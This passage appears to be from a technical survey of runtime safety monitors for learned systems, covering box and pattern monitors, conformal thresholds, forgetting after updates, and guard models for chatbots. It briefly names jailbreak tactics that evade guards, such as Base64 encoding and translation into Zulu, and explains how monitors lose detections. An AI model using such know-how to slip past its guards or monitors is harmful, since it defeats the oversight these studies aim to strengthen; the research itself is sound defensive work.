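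Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of forecasts that were poor enough to save, which left the new forecasters with less to learn from. With five rays missing, about 30% of forecasts exceeded the limit, compared with 44% with noise and 84% with five other vehicles. The new forecasters reduced the average error in predicted positions by about a fifth, compared with two fifths for noise and almost three fifths for the race car. The adaptive margin compensated for the remaining error by making the alarms more cautious.

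The training may also have contributed. Training for missing rays weighted errors on crash runs four times as heavily as errors on other runs, which could make the forecasts too pessimistic. Training for noise, where crashes were less common, excluded the crash runs. The study doesn't separate the effect of these choices from that of the data shortage.

These updates were also slow. In the first study, the forecaster originally trained for 55 passes through its data, but the update took 2,000 to 4,000. The race car's forecaster needed 80 more passes after its original 20, though it is a larger network. The researchers also chose the number of passes and the weighting separately for missing rays and for noise, which an operator could do only after finding out what had changed.

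Both studies assume that the monitor receives error-free data on the vehicle's state and every obstacle. The missing rays therefore changed how the car drove, but the monitor still received true positions. On a real car, a damaged sensor could cause errors in both the controller and the monitor.

One test with three missing rays shows why it helps to keep the old forecaster. The original did badly at the corners of the corridor. The new one, trained further on the saved stretches, did well at the corners but worse than the original on the straights, so the monitor had to switch between them within a single lap. There are no results for the enlarged set of forecasters under the original conditions, so it is unknown how much switching worsens performance when nothing has changed.

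### Storing accepted activations

Instead of models, Cheng and colleagues store on-off patterns of neurons, and allowing more neurons to differ from a stored pattern enlarges the accepted region. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with 40 monitored neurons, their figures imply these rates:

| Neurons allowed to differ | False-alarm rate | Share of misclassified images flagged |
|---|---|---|
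| 0 | 6.9% | 69% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 16% |

Allowing two neurons to differ removes nearly all false alarms, but also more than three quarters of the correct alarms. Each stored pattern then covers 821 patterns: itself, 40 that differ in one neuron and 780 that differ in two.

On-off patterns don't record how strongly a neuron responds. Box monitors, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling introduced in 2020, store ranges of neuron values instead. They sort the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored neuron within each cluster. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts an image if its neuron values lie inside any box for the predicted class.

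### Why a growing region can only lose alarms

Suppose a box monitor checks two neurons and accepts values from 0 to 4 for the first and from 0 to 3 for the second. The operator replaces the camera, and a safe run with values (6, 2) causes a false alarm. The operator extends the first range to 6, and the alarm stops.

The monitor still accepts everything it accepted before, so false alarms that the operator has already removed can't return, and in this respect enlarging the region causes no forgetting. But a failure at (5, 1) no longer raises the alarm. Under any conditions, old or new, enlarging the region can lower the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, but it can never raise either.

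The operator could instead add a small second box around the new case, from 5.5 to 6.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. The monitor would still catch the failure at (5, 1), but it would raise a false alarm on the next safe run at (5.4, 2), so the operator would have to add boxes more often.

Mistakes accumulate because this process never removes a region. If a person approves 500 additions and is wrong about 2% of them, the monitor has ten regions built around failures, and it raises no alarm when one of those failures recurs.

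The opposite holds for a monitor that stores examples of danger, such as known attacks on a chatbot. Adding an example can't make the monitor miss anything it already detected, but it can cause more false alarms. These are easier to notice than missed failures because someone has to deal with every alarm.

### Labels from a person during use

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, turned the box monitor into one that adapts during use, with a person who labels the inputs it flags. It replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance from the centre of a cluster,

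d = maxᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

where pᵢ is the value of neuron i, cᵢ the centre of the cluster in that dimension and rᵢ half the width of its box. If the cluster's centre is also the centre of its box, a distance of 1 means that the input lies on the edge. In the camera example, with the centre at (2, 1.5), the safe case at (6, 2) has a distance of 2.

The monitor raises an alarm if the distance from an input to the nearest cluster of the predicted class exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1. A person then supplies the correct label, and the alarm was false if the network's prediction matches it. Once fewer than 90% of alarms are correct, the monitor recomputes the cluster centres and moves the threshold towards the distance of the falsely flagged input. The threshold moves less when the class has more labelled examples.

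A higher threshold enlarges the region in every direction. Raising it to 2 in the camera example would accept values from −2 to 6 for the first neuron and from −1.5 to 4.5 for the second, an area four times as large, even though the safe case was unusual in only one dimension. Because the centres also move, some inputs near the old edge may fall outside again, so this monitor doesn't fully keep the guarantee that false alarms won't return.

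If the network was wrong, the input may belong to a class the network hasn't learned. Once enough examples of that class have arrived (usually 5% of the average number per class in the training data), the method trains a copy of the network to recognise the class and gives the monitor new clusters. The copy only supports the monitor and doesn't replace the deployed network.

The experiments used five sets of images and networks trained on about half of the classes. Each monitor could request only a limited number of labels. The table compares the adaptive monitor with fixed boxes and with a rule that flags any prediction in which the network's confidence is below 0.9. Each cell gives the precision, averaged over five runs, and the highest number of classes learned:

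| Images (number of classes) | Label limit | Adaptive monitor | Fixed boxes | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (10) | 3,000 | 0.81, 10 | 0.60, 10 | 0.71, 10 |
| Fashion MNIST (10) | 3,000 | 0.74, 9 | 0.54, 9 | 0.70, 10 |
| CIFAR10 photographs (10) | 2,500 | 0.75, 10 | 0.61, 10 | 0.53, 10 |
| German traffic signs (43) | 1,960 | 0.67, 37 | 0.70, 38 | 0.75, 34 |
| EMNIST characters (47) | 11,280 | 0.81, 42 | 0.71, 47 | 0.69, 47 |

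The adaptive monitor wasted the fewest labels on every set except the traffic signs. It also made the fewest requests on those four sets, because it made them less often as it adapted. But a monitor that raises fewer alarms discovers new classes more slowly. On the EMNIST characters, the adaptive monitor found 42 of the 47 classes, while both of the less precise monitors found them all.

The adapted networks also did worse on the new classes, having seen few examples of them. On the CIFAR10 photographs, the final network was right 54% of the time, compared with 79% for a network trained on all classes from the start. On the traffic signs, the gap was only one percentage point.

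Precision is a weak measure for a monitor like this because it counts only the inputs that the monitor flagged. If the threshold rises so far that the monitor misses new classes, precision can still be high. Nobody labels the unflagged inputs, so the monitor never gets the labels that would lower the threshold again.

New classes also made up about half of the inputs at the start, far more than in most deployments. A monitor whose alarms are 80% correct under those conditions would be correct only about 4% of the time it raised an alarm if 1% of inputs were new. Lukina and colleagues leave rare novelties to future work. They also assume that a person is always available and always right, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for some medical images.

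### Later monitors with graded scores

More recent work has mostly made stored regions more precise. *Monitizer* (2024) describes a tool for choosing monitors from a library of 19 and tuning each one to the user's objective. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant of the pattern monitor that counts how many neurons fall outside stored limits and raises an alarm when the count is too high.

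Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) do the same for boxes in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Their score counts the monitored values outside the best-fitting box. They also monitor several layers of the network at once, where the original used one. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones was 0.94 when the unfamiliar images came from very different collections and 0.91 when they looked similar. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the corresponding values were 0.88 and 0.77.

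A new box can only lower these scores, because the monitor uses the box that fits best. If the threshold stays fixed, adding a box can therefore still only remove alarms. But with a graded score, the operator can then lower the threshold, using held-out safe cases to bring the false-alarm rate back up to its target. This may recover some of the lost detections, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no test.

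The number of boxes also affects the ranking. Yahiaoui and colleagues set it to roughly the square root of the number of training images per class, up to 70 boxes for each CIFAR-10 class and 22 for each CIFAR-100 class. More boxes improved the ranking on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, they slightly worsened it for similar-looking images, because the highest and lowest values in a small cluster are unreliable. A box built from the first few runs under a new condition would have the same weakness. The experiments used fixed sets of images, so they don't test how well the boxes work after repeated updates.

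*Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) applies the idea to a driving system that labels every pixel of a street scene. The base network stays frozen, and each new class, such as scooters or shopping trolleys, gets its own small output network, or head. The unfamiliarity score compares how well a pixel fits a model of unknown objects with how well it fits the best-matching known class. Once a new head recognises scooters, they stop counting as unknown, without any retraining of the detector.

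This score has the same one-way property as the boxes, because a new head can only improve an object's match with the known classes and make it look more familiar. If the scooter head also responds to wheelchairs, the system no longer flags them as unknown. Shoeb and colleagues trained their heads to keep new classes apart from old ones, but this can't ensure that the new classes stay apart from those the system has never seen. They report how well the system detected unknown objects before they added 16 classes, but not afterwards.

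### Choosing the wrong stored model

A stored model is useful only if the monitor selects it at the right time, and each added model is another one the monitor could select by mistake. Suppose the right model catches 90% of failures, the wrong one catches 50%, and a single model for all conditions would catch 80%. The stored models then catch more failures than the single model only if the monitor selects correctly more than 75% of the time.

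The rule of Lin and colleagues always picks the closest group, even under conditions that no forecaster was trained on. A poor choice soon increases the forecast errors, which widens the margin. The forecasters share this margin, so errors at the corners also make the monitor more cautious on the straights. A monitor that predicts success or failure for a whole run gets no such quick correction.

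In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) measured a similar problem in a controller for a simulated two-legged walker whose torso suddenly becomes three or five times as heavy. The original controller stays unchanged, and a separate small network for each torso weight learns corrections to its actions. A frozen image encoder compares recent camera images with stored averages for normal conditions and for each known change. If the images look normal, the system applies no correction.

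The corrections improved walking with both heavier torsos, on the first encounter and again on a second one with new random seeds, without harming normal walking. Retraining the original controller either failed to help or made it worse under normal conditions. The encoder reliably distinguished normal conditions from changed ones but not one change from another, perhaps because the two heavier torsos look too similar. Zhao therefore assigned the corrections by hand and automated only the decision whether to use one.

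The same division would suit many monitors. An operator often has a record of which camera is installed, which product is on the line or which version of a policy is running, and can use it to select the stored model without guessing. Changes that nobody records, such as wear or a new kind of user, still require automatic selection. When conditions match no stored group, the monitor needs another option, such as raising an alarm or using a cautious default.

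### Memory, lookup time and deletion

Accepted regions take up little memory. A box over 256 neurons needs 512 numbers, or about two kilobytes, so a thousand boxes take about two megabytes. Cheng and colleagues store patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph with one yes-or-no test per neuron. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the graph contains. In practice, such a graph can handle only about 200 neurons, so only some of the neurons in a larger layer can be monitored. For the stop-sign monitor, Cheng and colleagues kept a quarter of 84 neurons, chosen by their influence on the network's decision.

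Additional models need more storage. Each head in the street-scene system has about 1.3 million parameters, 4% of the original network, so sixteen separate heads would increase the network's size by about two thirds. Shoeb and colleagues suggest training several new classes together so that they share features, or removing redundant parameters, but did not test either.

A monitor that stores every case has more cases to search as it runs. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a monitor that keeps all of a model's past decisions and raises an alarm when two similar inputs led to different outputs. A direct search has to compare each new case with every stored one, so the monitor keeps older decisions in a search index, which it rebuilds at intervals, and searches only the latest decisions directly.

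On the smaller benchmarks, direct search was fastest, so indexes are worthwhile only when the store is large. The monitors were also run on a stream of 10.5 million decisions with 12 or 24 features each, where the best method depended on the number of features and on how similarity was measured. For the largest image models, with about 150,000 numbers per input, a check took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. That may be acceptable for reviewing loan decisions, but it is too slow for a robot that issues new movement commands every half second.

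Merging accepted regions saves space but can make the monitor miss failures. In the camera example, the smallest box containing both the original box and the small new one spans 0 to 6.5 on the first axis and 0 to 3 on the second. It includes the failure at (5, 1), which was outside both boxes. Before merging two boxes, an operator should therefore check whether the merged box contains any recorded failures. Merging two models is safer if the single replacement catches the same held-out failures as the pair.

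Deleting a region is the only way to make the monitor stricter without changing its threshold. It restores the alarms the region suppressed, including the false ones. A region for a camera that no longer exists is therefore a good candidate for deletion, but one for winter light is not, even after eight months without use. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Lukina and colleagues include a rule for deleting regions, so there is little experimental evidence on which ones to keep.

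A new version of the monitored network can make every stored region obsolete. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of networks that predict how a scene will develop, warns that a new encoder can invalidate calibration based on the old one's internal states. The same values may now represent something else, so an old region might accept failures and reject safe cases. An operator who has kept the inputs behind each region can rebuild the regions by running those inputs through the new network, but has to start again without them.

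## Forgetting earlier calibration

A change to the network can make stored regions obsolete, and a much smaller change can make thresholds obsolete. An update that trains the monitor on one condition also changes its scores under the others, often without changing its answers.

### The same answers with different scores

Suppose a guard model estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. Its top answer is "harmful" when that probability is above 0.5, but the operator also wants to catch doubtful prompts and sets the alarm threshold at 0.2. The operator then trains the guard on a new kind of attack, which makes it more confident by squaring the odds of harm it gives for every prompt. A prompt at 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1 and stays there. A prompt at 0.8 (4 to 1) rises to 0.94 (16 to 1), and one at 0.3 (3 to 7) falls to 0.16 (9 to 49), below the alarm threshold.

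Accuracy is unchanged because no prompt crosses 0.5, and AUROC is unchanged because the prompts keep their order. But harmful prompts that used to score between 0.2 and 0.33 no longer trigger the alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.06 would restore the old operating point almost exactly, yet an operator who tests only accuracy has no reason to do it.

### Coverage and accuracy over a sequence of tasks

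In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured how far accuracy and calibration diverge when a language model learns one task after another. They fine-tuned five models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on eight sequences of tasks. Seven sequences consisted of classification or multiple-choice tasks on subjects such as law, medicine and news.

The researchers first used split conformal prediction to set a threshold for each task, with a target of 90% coverage, the share of cases whose prediction set contains the right label. A label's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 2.3, for example, the set contains every label with a probability of about 10% or more. After each round of training, they measured the accuracy of the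 top answer and the coverage with the old thresholds.

By the end of the seven sequences, coverage had fallen by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. The two declines differed most for Llama-3 8B on GLUE, a collection of language tests, where coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more coverage because their probabilities are more extreme. The larger Llama model lost more coverage than the smaller one, but the larger Pythia model lost less.

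To find out what drives the loss, they compared two possible predictors across all tasks and training steps of one run, with Pythia-1.4B on GLUE. The change in accuracy explained 18% of the variance in coverage changes, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between old and new scores explained 89%. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because coverage is the share of correct labels with scores at or below the threshold and so can't change by more than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

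Accuracy also could explain little in this run, because the model was close to guessing on several tasks. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 0.30 on MNLI, which has three possible answers, and 0.39 on QNLI and 0.49 on RTE, which each have two. A model that guesses has almost no accuracy to lose, so steady accuracy on these tasks shows little.

The most dramatic change in the run was on MNLI, where coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after one round of training on an unrelated task. The model had not yet trained on MNLI, so the drop came from a stale threshold rather than from forgetting something it had learned. Accuracy was about 0.30, so coverage of 0.34 suggests that the prediction sets had shrunk to little more than the top answer.

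In the same run, though, average coverage over the six tasks rose slightly, to 0.93 after the last round, when it was 1.00 on two of them. Over three runs of this model and sequence, coverage fell by an average of 15 points, and Shihab and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also give no starting accuracies for the larger models. The claim that stale thresholds drift is well supported, but the size of the effect is less certain.

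These models were task classifiers rather than safety monitors, but the same mechanism applies to monitors because an alarm threshold also depends on how scores are distributed near it. For a threshold set on safe cases, coverage corresponds to the share of safe cases that raise no alarm. A fall in coverage from 0.92 to 0.61 would raise the false alarm rate from 8% to 39%, and a rise to 1.00 would eliminate false alarms but probably increase missed failures. The size of such changes in a monitor that learns one condition after another is unknown.

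In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a fine-tuning method designed to preserve a language model's abilities while it learns new ones. They trained a model first to use software tools and then to answer science questions, and asked it to state its confidence in each answer. On the science questions, stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by an average of 51 percentage points. A modified version of the method reduced this gap to 13 points with similar accuracy. The test shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. It doesn't show that the model forgot an earlier calibration, because science was the newest task.

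*A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris, 2025) also connected conformal prediction with forgetting before Shihab and colleagues did. The paper used conformal prediction to track a model's confidence on tasks the model had already learned. On four datasets, this measure correlated strongly with accuracy on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether an old threshold still gives its stated coverage.

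### What replay and weight penalties protect

The usual remedies for forgetting try to preserve accuracy. Experience replay stores some training examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into each new round of training, so that the model has to fit old and new cases together. Weight penalties discourage changes to weights that mattered before. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known example, adds this term to the training loss:

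(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier tasks, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old answers depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the anchor. Jadhav and colleagues use the same kind of anchor for their robot monitor, but treat all weights as equally important.

Shihab and colleagues tested ten such methods, counting two sizes of replay separately, on Llama-3 8B and a sequence that mixed several kinds of task. The table gives four of them:

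| Method | Accuracy loss (points) | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Replay of 1% of old examples | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| Replay of 5% of old examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |

Replaying 5% of the examples prevented four fifths of the accuracy loss but less than a third of the coverage loss. None of the ten methods brought the coverage loss below 22.8 points.

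These methods probably lose earlier calibration because they reward the right answer without constraining its score. When a model trains on a replayed example that it already answers correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. It also trains on the same examples repeatedly, so their scores stop resembling those of new cases from the same task. Weight penalties still allow small changes to the weights, which can move a score across a threshold without changing the answer.

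Another approach is to preserve the scores themselves. DER++, a replay method, does this by storing the network's raw outputs with each old example and penalising later departures from them. *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024), the first study of the subject, tested DER++ and measured calibration in the other sense, as the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

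When a network learned to predict good moves in five Atari games, one after another, this gap was 49 points with ordinary replay (29% accuracy) and 12.5 points with DER++ (32% accuracy). But on satellite images both methods had a gap of about 11 points, and on CIFAR-100 photographs the gap was 38 points with replay and 36 with DER++. Learning without Forgetting also preserves old outputs, but only on the new task's inputs, which may be why it improved coverage so little in the table above. Storing old outputs can help, but recalibration is still necessary.

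### Recomputing every threshold after an update

Calibration replay, the remedy that Shihab and colleagues propose, lets the scores move and then moves the thresholds to match. It needs a calibration buffer for each task:

1. When the model has learned a task, set aside about 200 labelled cases from it and never train on them.
2. After every later update, run all the stored cases through the current model and compute their scores again.
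3. For each task, set the conformal threshold again, which for 90% coverage is the 181st smallest of its 200 new scores.
4. When a new case arrives, use the threshold for its task.

Their recovery theorem states that each threshold then has at least 90% coverage on its own task, however the update changed the model. The proof treats the updated model as fixed and repeats the ranking argument for split conformal prediction without using the old scores. This works because the 200 stored cases had no influence on the model's weights, and it gives coverage of at least 181/201, or just over 90%.

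The theorem still requires exchangeability, so a buffer goes out of date if its own operating condition changes. As with any conformal threshold, the true coverage also varies with which calibration examples are drawn, here with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Because the same buffer is reused after every update, an unlucky draw can affect every later threshold.

In the experiments, calibration replay reduced the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to 1.4. On the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B, the remaining loss was 4.8 points with 50 cases per task, 1.8 with 200 and 0.6 with 1,000. These losses are roughly as large as the chance variation between buffers, so they don't necessarily mean that the theorem failed.

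Two of the paper's other claims for the method are doubtful. One table lists an accuracy loss of only 1.9 points for calibration replay on the mixed sequence, but changing a threshold can't change the top answer, and another table lists a loss of eight points for the same case. Shihab and colleagues also say that the method needs far less memory than ordinary replay, comparing 1,600 stored cases for eight tasks with about 100,000. But each task in their experiments had 10,000 training examples, so replaying 1% of them would require storing only 800 across eight tasks.

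Shire and Kim ran the closest test on a real safety monitor, but they only reset a single threshold and kept the probe frozen. Nobody has yet tested separate buffers on a monitor that keeps learning.

For many monitors, 200 cases per condition would be either too many to collect or too few to be precise. On real robot arms, Jadhav and colleagues had far fewer. A guardrail can collect harmless prompts easily, but with a target of 1% false alarms, its threshold would be the second-highest of 200 scores, and the resulting false-alarm rate would have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Keeping the miss rate steady in each condition would also require a buffer of unsafe cases for each, and unsafe cases are usually scarcer.

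### One threshold for several conditions

A simpler design would pool all the buffers and compute one threshold. Suppose a robot works equally often by day and by night. The risk scores of its safe runs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 by day and between 0.3 and 0.8 at night. A pooled threshold of 0.7 gives the intended false-alarm rate of 10% on average, but the rate is 0% by day and 20% at night. The monitor also misses every daytime failure that scores below 0.7, although a threshold of 0.45 would hold the daytime false-alarm rate at 10%.

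Shihab and colleagues prove that this limit is general. A pooled threshold guarantees coverage only for the mixture of tasks. On any one task, coverage can fall short by as much as the total variation distance between that task and the mixture, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. The actual shortfall is often smaller. In the example, the bound at night is 30 points, but the shortfall is 10. The worst case becomes more extreme with more conditions. If one of ten equally common conditions has safe scores above all the others, a pooled threshold at a 10% target can raise an alarm on every safe run in that condition.

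On the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B, they compared several ways to set the threshold after the last update:

| Threshold | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Old threshold, unchanged | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task's buffer | 12.8 |
| Old threshold, with model confidence rescaled for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all buffers pooled | 5.6 |
| Separate threshold for each task, 200 cases | 1.8 |
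| Separate threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh cases | 1.1 |

Pooling recovered most of the loss, so it may be good enough when conditions produce similar scores. But these results are averages over tasks, and the paper doesn't report the loss on the worst task, where a pooled threshold should do the most harm. Using only the latest task's buffer did much worse than pooling. An operator who recalibrates only on last week's runs makes the same mistake, unless the earlier conditions will not return.

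Li and colleagues had already applied the pooled approach to confidence. Their method, Replayed Calibration, keeps validation examples from earlier tasks and fits a single correction to these and the latest examples together. They report that it reduced calibration error in 34 of 36 comparisons with the same correction fitted to the latest task alone.

Li and colleagues left some corrections inside the network while it continued to learn, and accuracy fell sharply. With ordinary replay on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 40% without any correction, 23% with one fitted to the latest task and 15% with the replayed version. The correction was a single number that rescales the outputs. It can't change the top answer by itself, so the drop probably came from its effect on later training. A threshold kept outside the monitor's network avoids this problem.

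### Knowing which condition applies

Separate thresholds help only if the monitor can select the right one. The theorem assumes it can, but a robot may be unable to distinguish evening light from a dirty lens when an image is dim. In the day-and-night example, the night threshold for 10% false alarms is 0.75. If the monitor used the daytime threshold of 0.45 at night, 70% of safe runs would raise an alarm. Even if it made this mistake on only one night run in ten, the false-alarm rate at night would be 16%.

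Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, try to infer the condition from the data. They study image classifiers that learn new classes in stages, and they correct the classifier's confidence by dividing the network's raw outputs by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the classifier less confident. Earlier methods used one temperature for all tasks, but the right temperature differs between tasks because these classifiers are usually most confident about the newest one.

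DATS stores the average internal features of each class and measures how far each class lies from those of the newest task. When a set of test images arrives, the method matches each image to the nearest stored class, keeps the most common classes that together account for at least 60% of the images, and averages their distances. It uses this average to set one temperature for all the images in the set.

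A correction shared across conditions can worsen calibration for one of them. On five image datasets, Replayed Calibration with a single temperature reduced the average calibration error but increased the error on the newest task by 6 to 15 points. DATS changed the newest task's error by −2.7 to +0.2 points, and its average error was lower than Replayed Calibration's on all five datasets.

DATS avoids the hardest part of the problem, however, because each test set comes from a single task and the method uses the whole set to choose a temperature. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that the matched classes may be a poor guide when the stream changes quickly. A robot that spends a whole shift in one place could collect enough images to choose a temperature this way. But a chatbot receives prompts in different languages and on different subjects within the same second, and its guard has to judge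 each one immediately.

As with stored models, the operator's records can show which threshold applies in some deployments. Otherwise, the operator can use the highest threshold everywhere. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target in every known condition, but it misses more failures in conditions where scores are low. The lowest threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The better choice depends on the consequences of an alarm, so it can't be determined from the theorem.

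### A guard that learns new attacks

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go unmeasured when a real guard learns from new attacks. The paper starts with evidence that a frozen guard has a ranking or threshold problem worth fixing. Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters flagged 72% of harmful prompts in plain English, but only 12% of the same kind of prompt encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

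The paper's own guard is a small language model with 137 million parameters that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also measures how far a prompt's internal features lie from the averages for safe and unsafe training prompts. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances, the prompt counts as unfamiliar and triggers an update. The update uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

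For each of ten kinds of attack, Yang and colleagues updated the guard on one prompt at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same kind. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though the hardest attack took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. The median detection rate after all updates was 100%.

On 954 familiar prompts, the guard's F1 score stayed between 85% and 86% and never moved by more than 0.4 points. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard forgot very little. But F1 is a poor substitute for calibration or the false-alarm rate, and they report neither after the updates.

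Of the familiar prompts, 640 were unsafe and 314 were safe. The paper doesn't specify whether its F1 score refers to the unsafe class. If it does, a guard could score 85% by detecting 550 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 100 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 32%, or by detecting 620 and wrongly flagging 195, a false-alarm rate of 62%. A guard that flags every prompt would score 80%. Yang and colleagues report the same score when they update all the weights instead of using LoRA, so that version may have learned to flag nearly everything.

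The tests on new attacks can't rule this out, because every prompt in the tests and the updates was harmful. A guard that learned to treat all Base64 text as dangerous would detect 100% of Base64 attacks. Another attack translates harmful requests into Zulu, and a guard that learned to block all Zulu text would pass that test too, but nobody checked how the updated guard treats harmless questions in Zulu.

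Most of the tests also restarted from the original guard for each attack. In a separate run, one guard learned all ten attacks in sequence and detected 100% of each. But Yang and colleagues tested each attack only right after the guard had learned it, so the run doesn't show whether the guard still detected the first attack after learning the tenth. They also gave no F1 score on familiar prompts for this run.

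The detector that triggers the updates also has a calibration problem. Its distances depend on the guard's internal features, which the updates change, but the paper describes no step that recomputes the averages or the 99th percentile. A production system by the security company Sangfor recomputes its novelty threshold after each update. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that this prevents categories the guard has already learned from being counted as new.

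Ming and colleagues train the guard on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In the gambling training data, for example, the harmless prompts include requests for material that discourages gambling, so the guard can't succeed by blocking the whole subject. They credit harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones with keeping false alarms low.

*AdaptiveGuard* could use a similar check without new training. Its 314 familiar safe prompts are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate after each update. Harmless prompts in Base64 and Zulu would show what the guard has learned about each form of attack.

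## What the guarantees still promise once the monitor learns

Testing a guard after each update shows how it did on the test prompts. A guarantee goes further and bounds the errors on cases that have not arrived yet. Monitors can carry several kinds of guarantee, and an update affects each of them differently:

| Guarantee | Condition | Effect of an update | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate for one new case | The new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases | Old scores are no longer comparable with new ones | Rescore cases that the update did not train on, and reset the threshold |
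| Error rate for one new case under limited shift | The scores' distribution has moved by at most a stated amount | The update can add to the shift | Bound the shift again, or recalibrate |
| Long-run average under any shift | Every outcome arrives | None, if the monitor scores each case before learning from it | Leave the rule's error level where it was |
| Error rate in each known condition | Each condition has its own buffer, and the monitor knows which one applies | Every threshold can go out of date | Rescore every buffer, as in calibration replay |
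| Proof about a network | The weights and the range of inputs are those in the proof | The proof no longer applies | Prove it again, or show that the change is smaller than the proof's margin |

### A bound for the next case

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give the first kind of guarantee for a monitor that runs while a language model is generating text. At every step, a second model, the verifier, scores the output so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold, set using labeled held-out outputs.

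One version of the method, conformal risk control, bounds the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. For false alarms, this is equivalent to split conformal prediction, so with 99 safe outputs in the calibration set and a 10% target, at most nine may set off the alarm. A stricter version keeps the rate below its target for all but a small share of calibration sets. At 95% confidence, the bound Schirmer and colleagues use allows only three of the 99 to set off the alarm, so the monitor catches fewer unsafe outputs.

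Both versions kept false alarms within their targets on maths problems and on harmful conversations. They flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through, earlier than more complex monitors that accumulate evidence from step to step. How much they detected depended on the verifier. With a target of about 30% false alarms on solutions by Mistral-7B, a verifier trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of the wrong ones. Using the model's own token probabilities instead caught only about half, with the same guarantee on false alarms.

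Calibrating on unsafe outputs to limit missed detections also worked in the maths tests, but keeping misses rare led to many false alarms.

Shire and Kim point out that when the language model changes, the old scores may no longer satisfy the conditions for these bounds. They add that resetting the threshold on new scores could give a finite-sample guarantee if the benign prompts come from the population the monitor serves. Their own reset lacks this guarantee, but the conformal correction is small. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, it allows at most nine prompts to reach the threshold, rather than ten.

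Frequent updates make the stricter guarantee harder to maintain. If each of 20 updates gets a separate calibration set and a 95% guarantee, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds its target can be as high as 64%. Raising the confidence to 99.75% for each update keeps that chance below 5%, but requires more calibration cases or a more cautious threshold.

Even without updates, these conditions are hard to meet on a robot. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor with a conformal bound on false alarms, based on the highest smoothed score in each run. According to the paper, the bound does not strictly hold in real deployments, because the data are correlated over time and drift as the environment, operators and hardware change.

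### Scoring before learning

For a single-case bound to hold, a new labelled case can be used to train the risk score or to help set the threshold, but not both. For example, in a least-squares fit with one set of features per run, training on a run multiplies the gap between its score and its outcome by 1 − h, compared with a fit that leaves the run out. Here h is the run's leverage, meaning its influence on its own score. The average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of runs. With 20 weights and 100 runs, h averages 0.2, so a safe run that would have scored 0.5 if left out typically scores about 0.4, and a threshold based on such scores would be about a fifth too low.

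The operator can instead randomly assign each new case to either training or the calibration buffer. Choosing the most surprising cases for training would also bias the threshold, because the buffer would lose the safe cases with the highest scores.

The long-run bound of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) lets one case do both jobs, as long as they happen in this order:

1. The monitor scores the case with its current weights and decides whether to raise an alarm.
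2. The outcome arrives, and the rule adjusts its error level or threshold.
3. The monitor learns from the case.

Replacing the risk score halfway through the stream doesn't break the bound, because the scores never enter the sum used to derive it. They affect only whether each case counts as an error, and the error level stays within its limits however the scores were produced.

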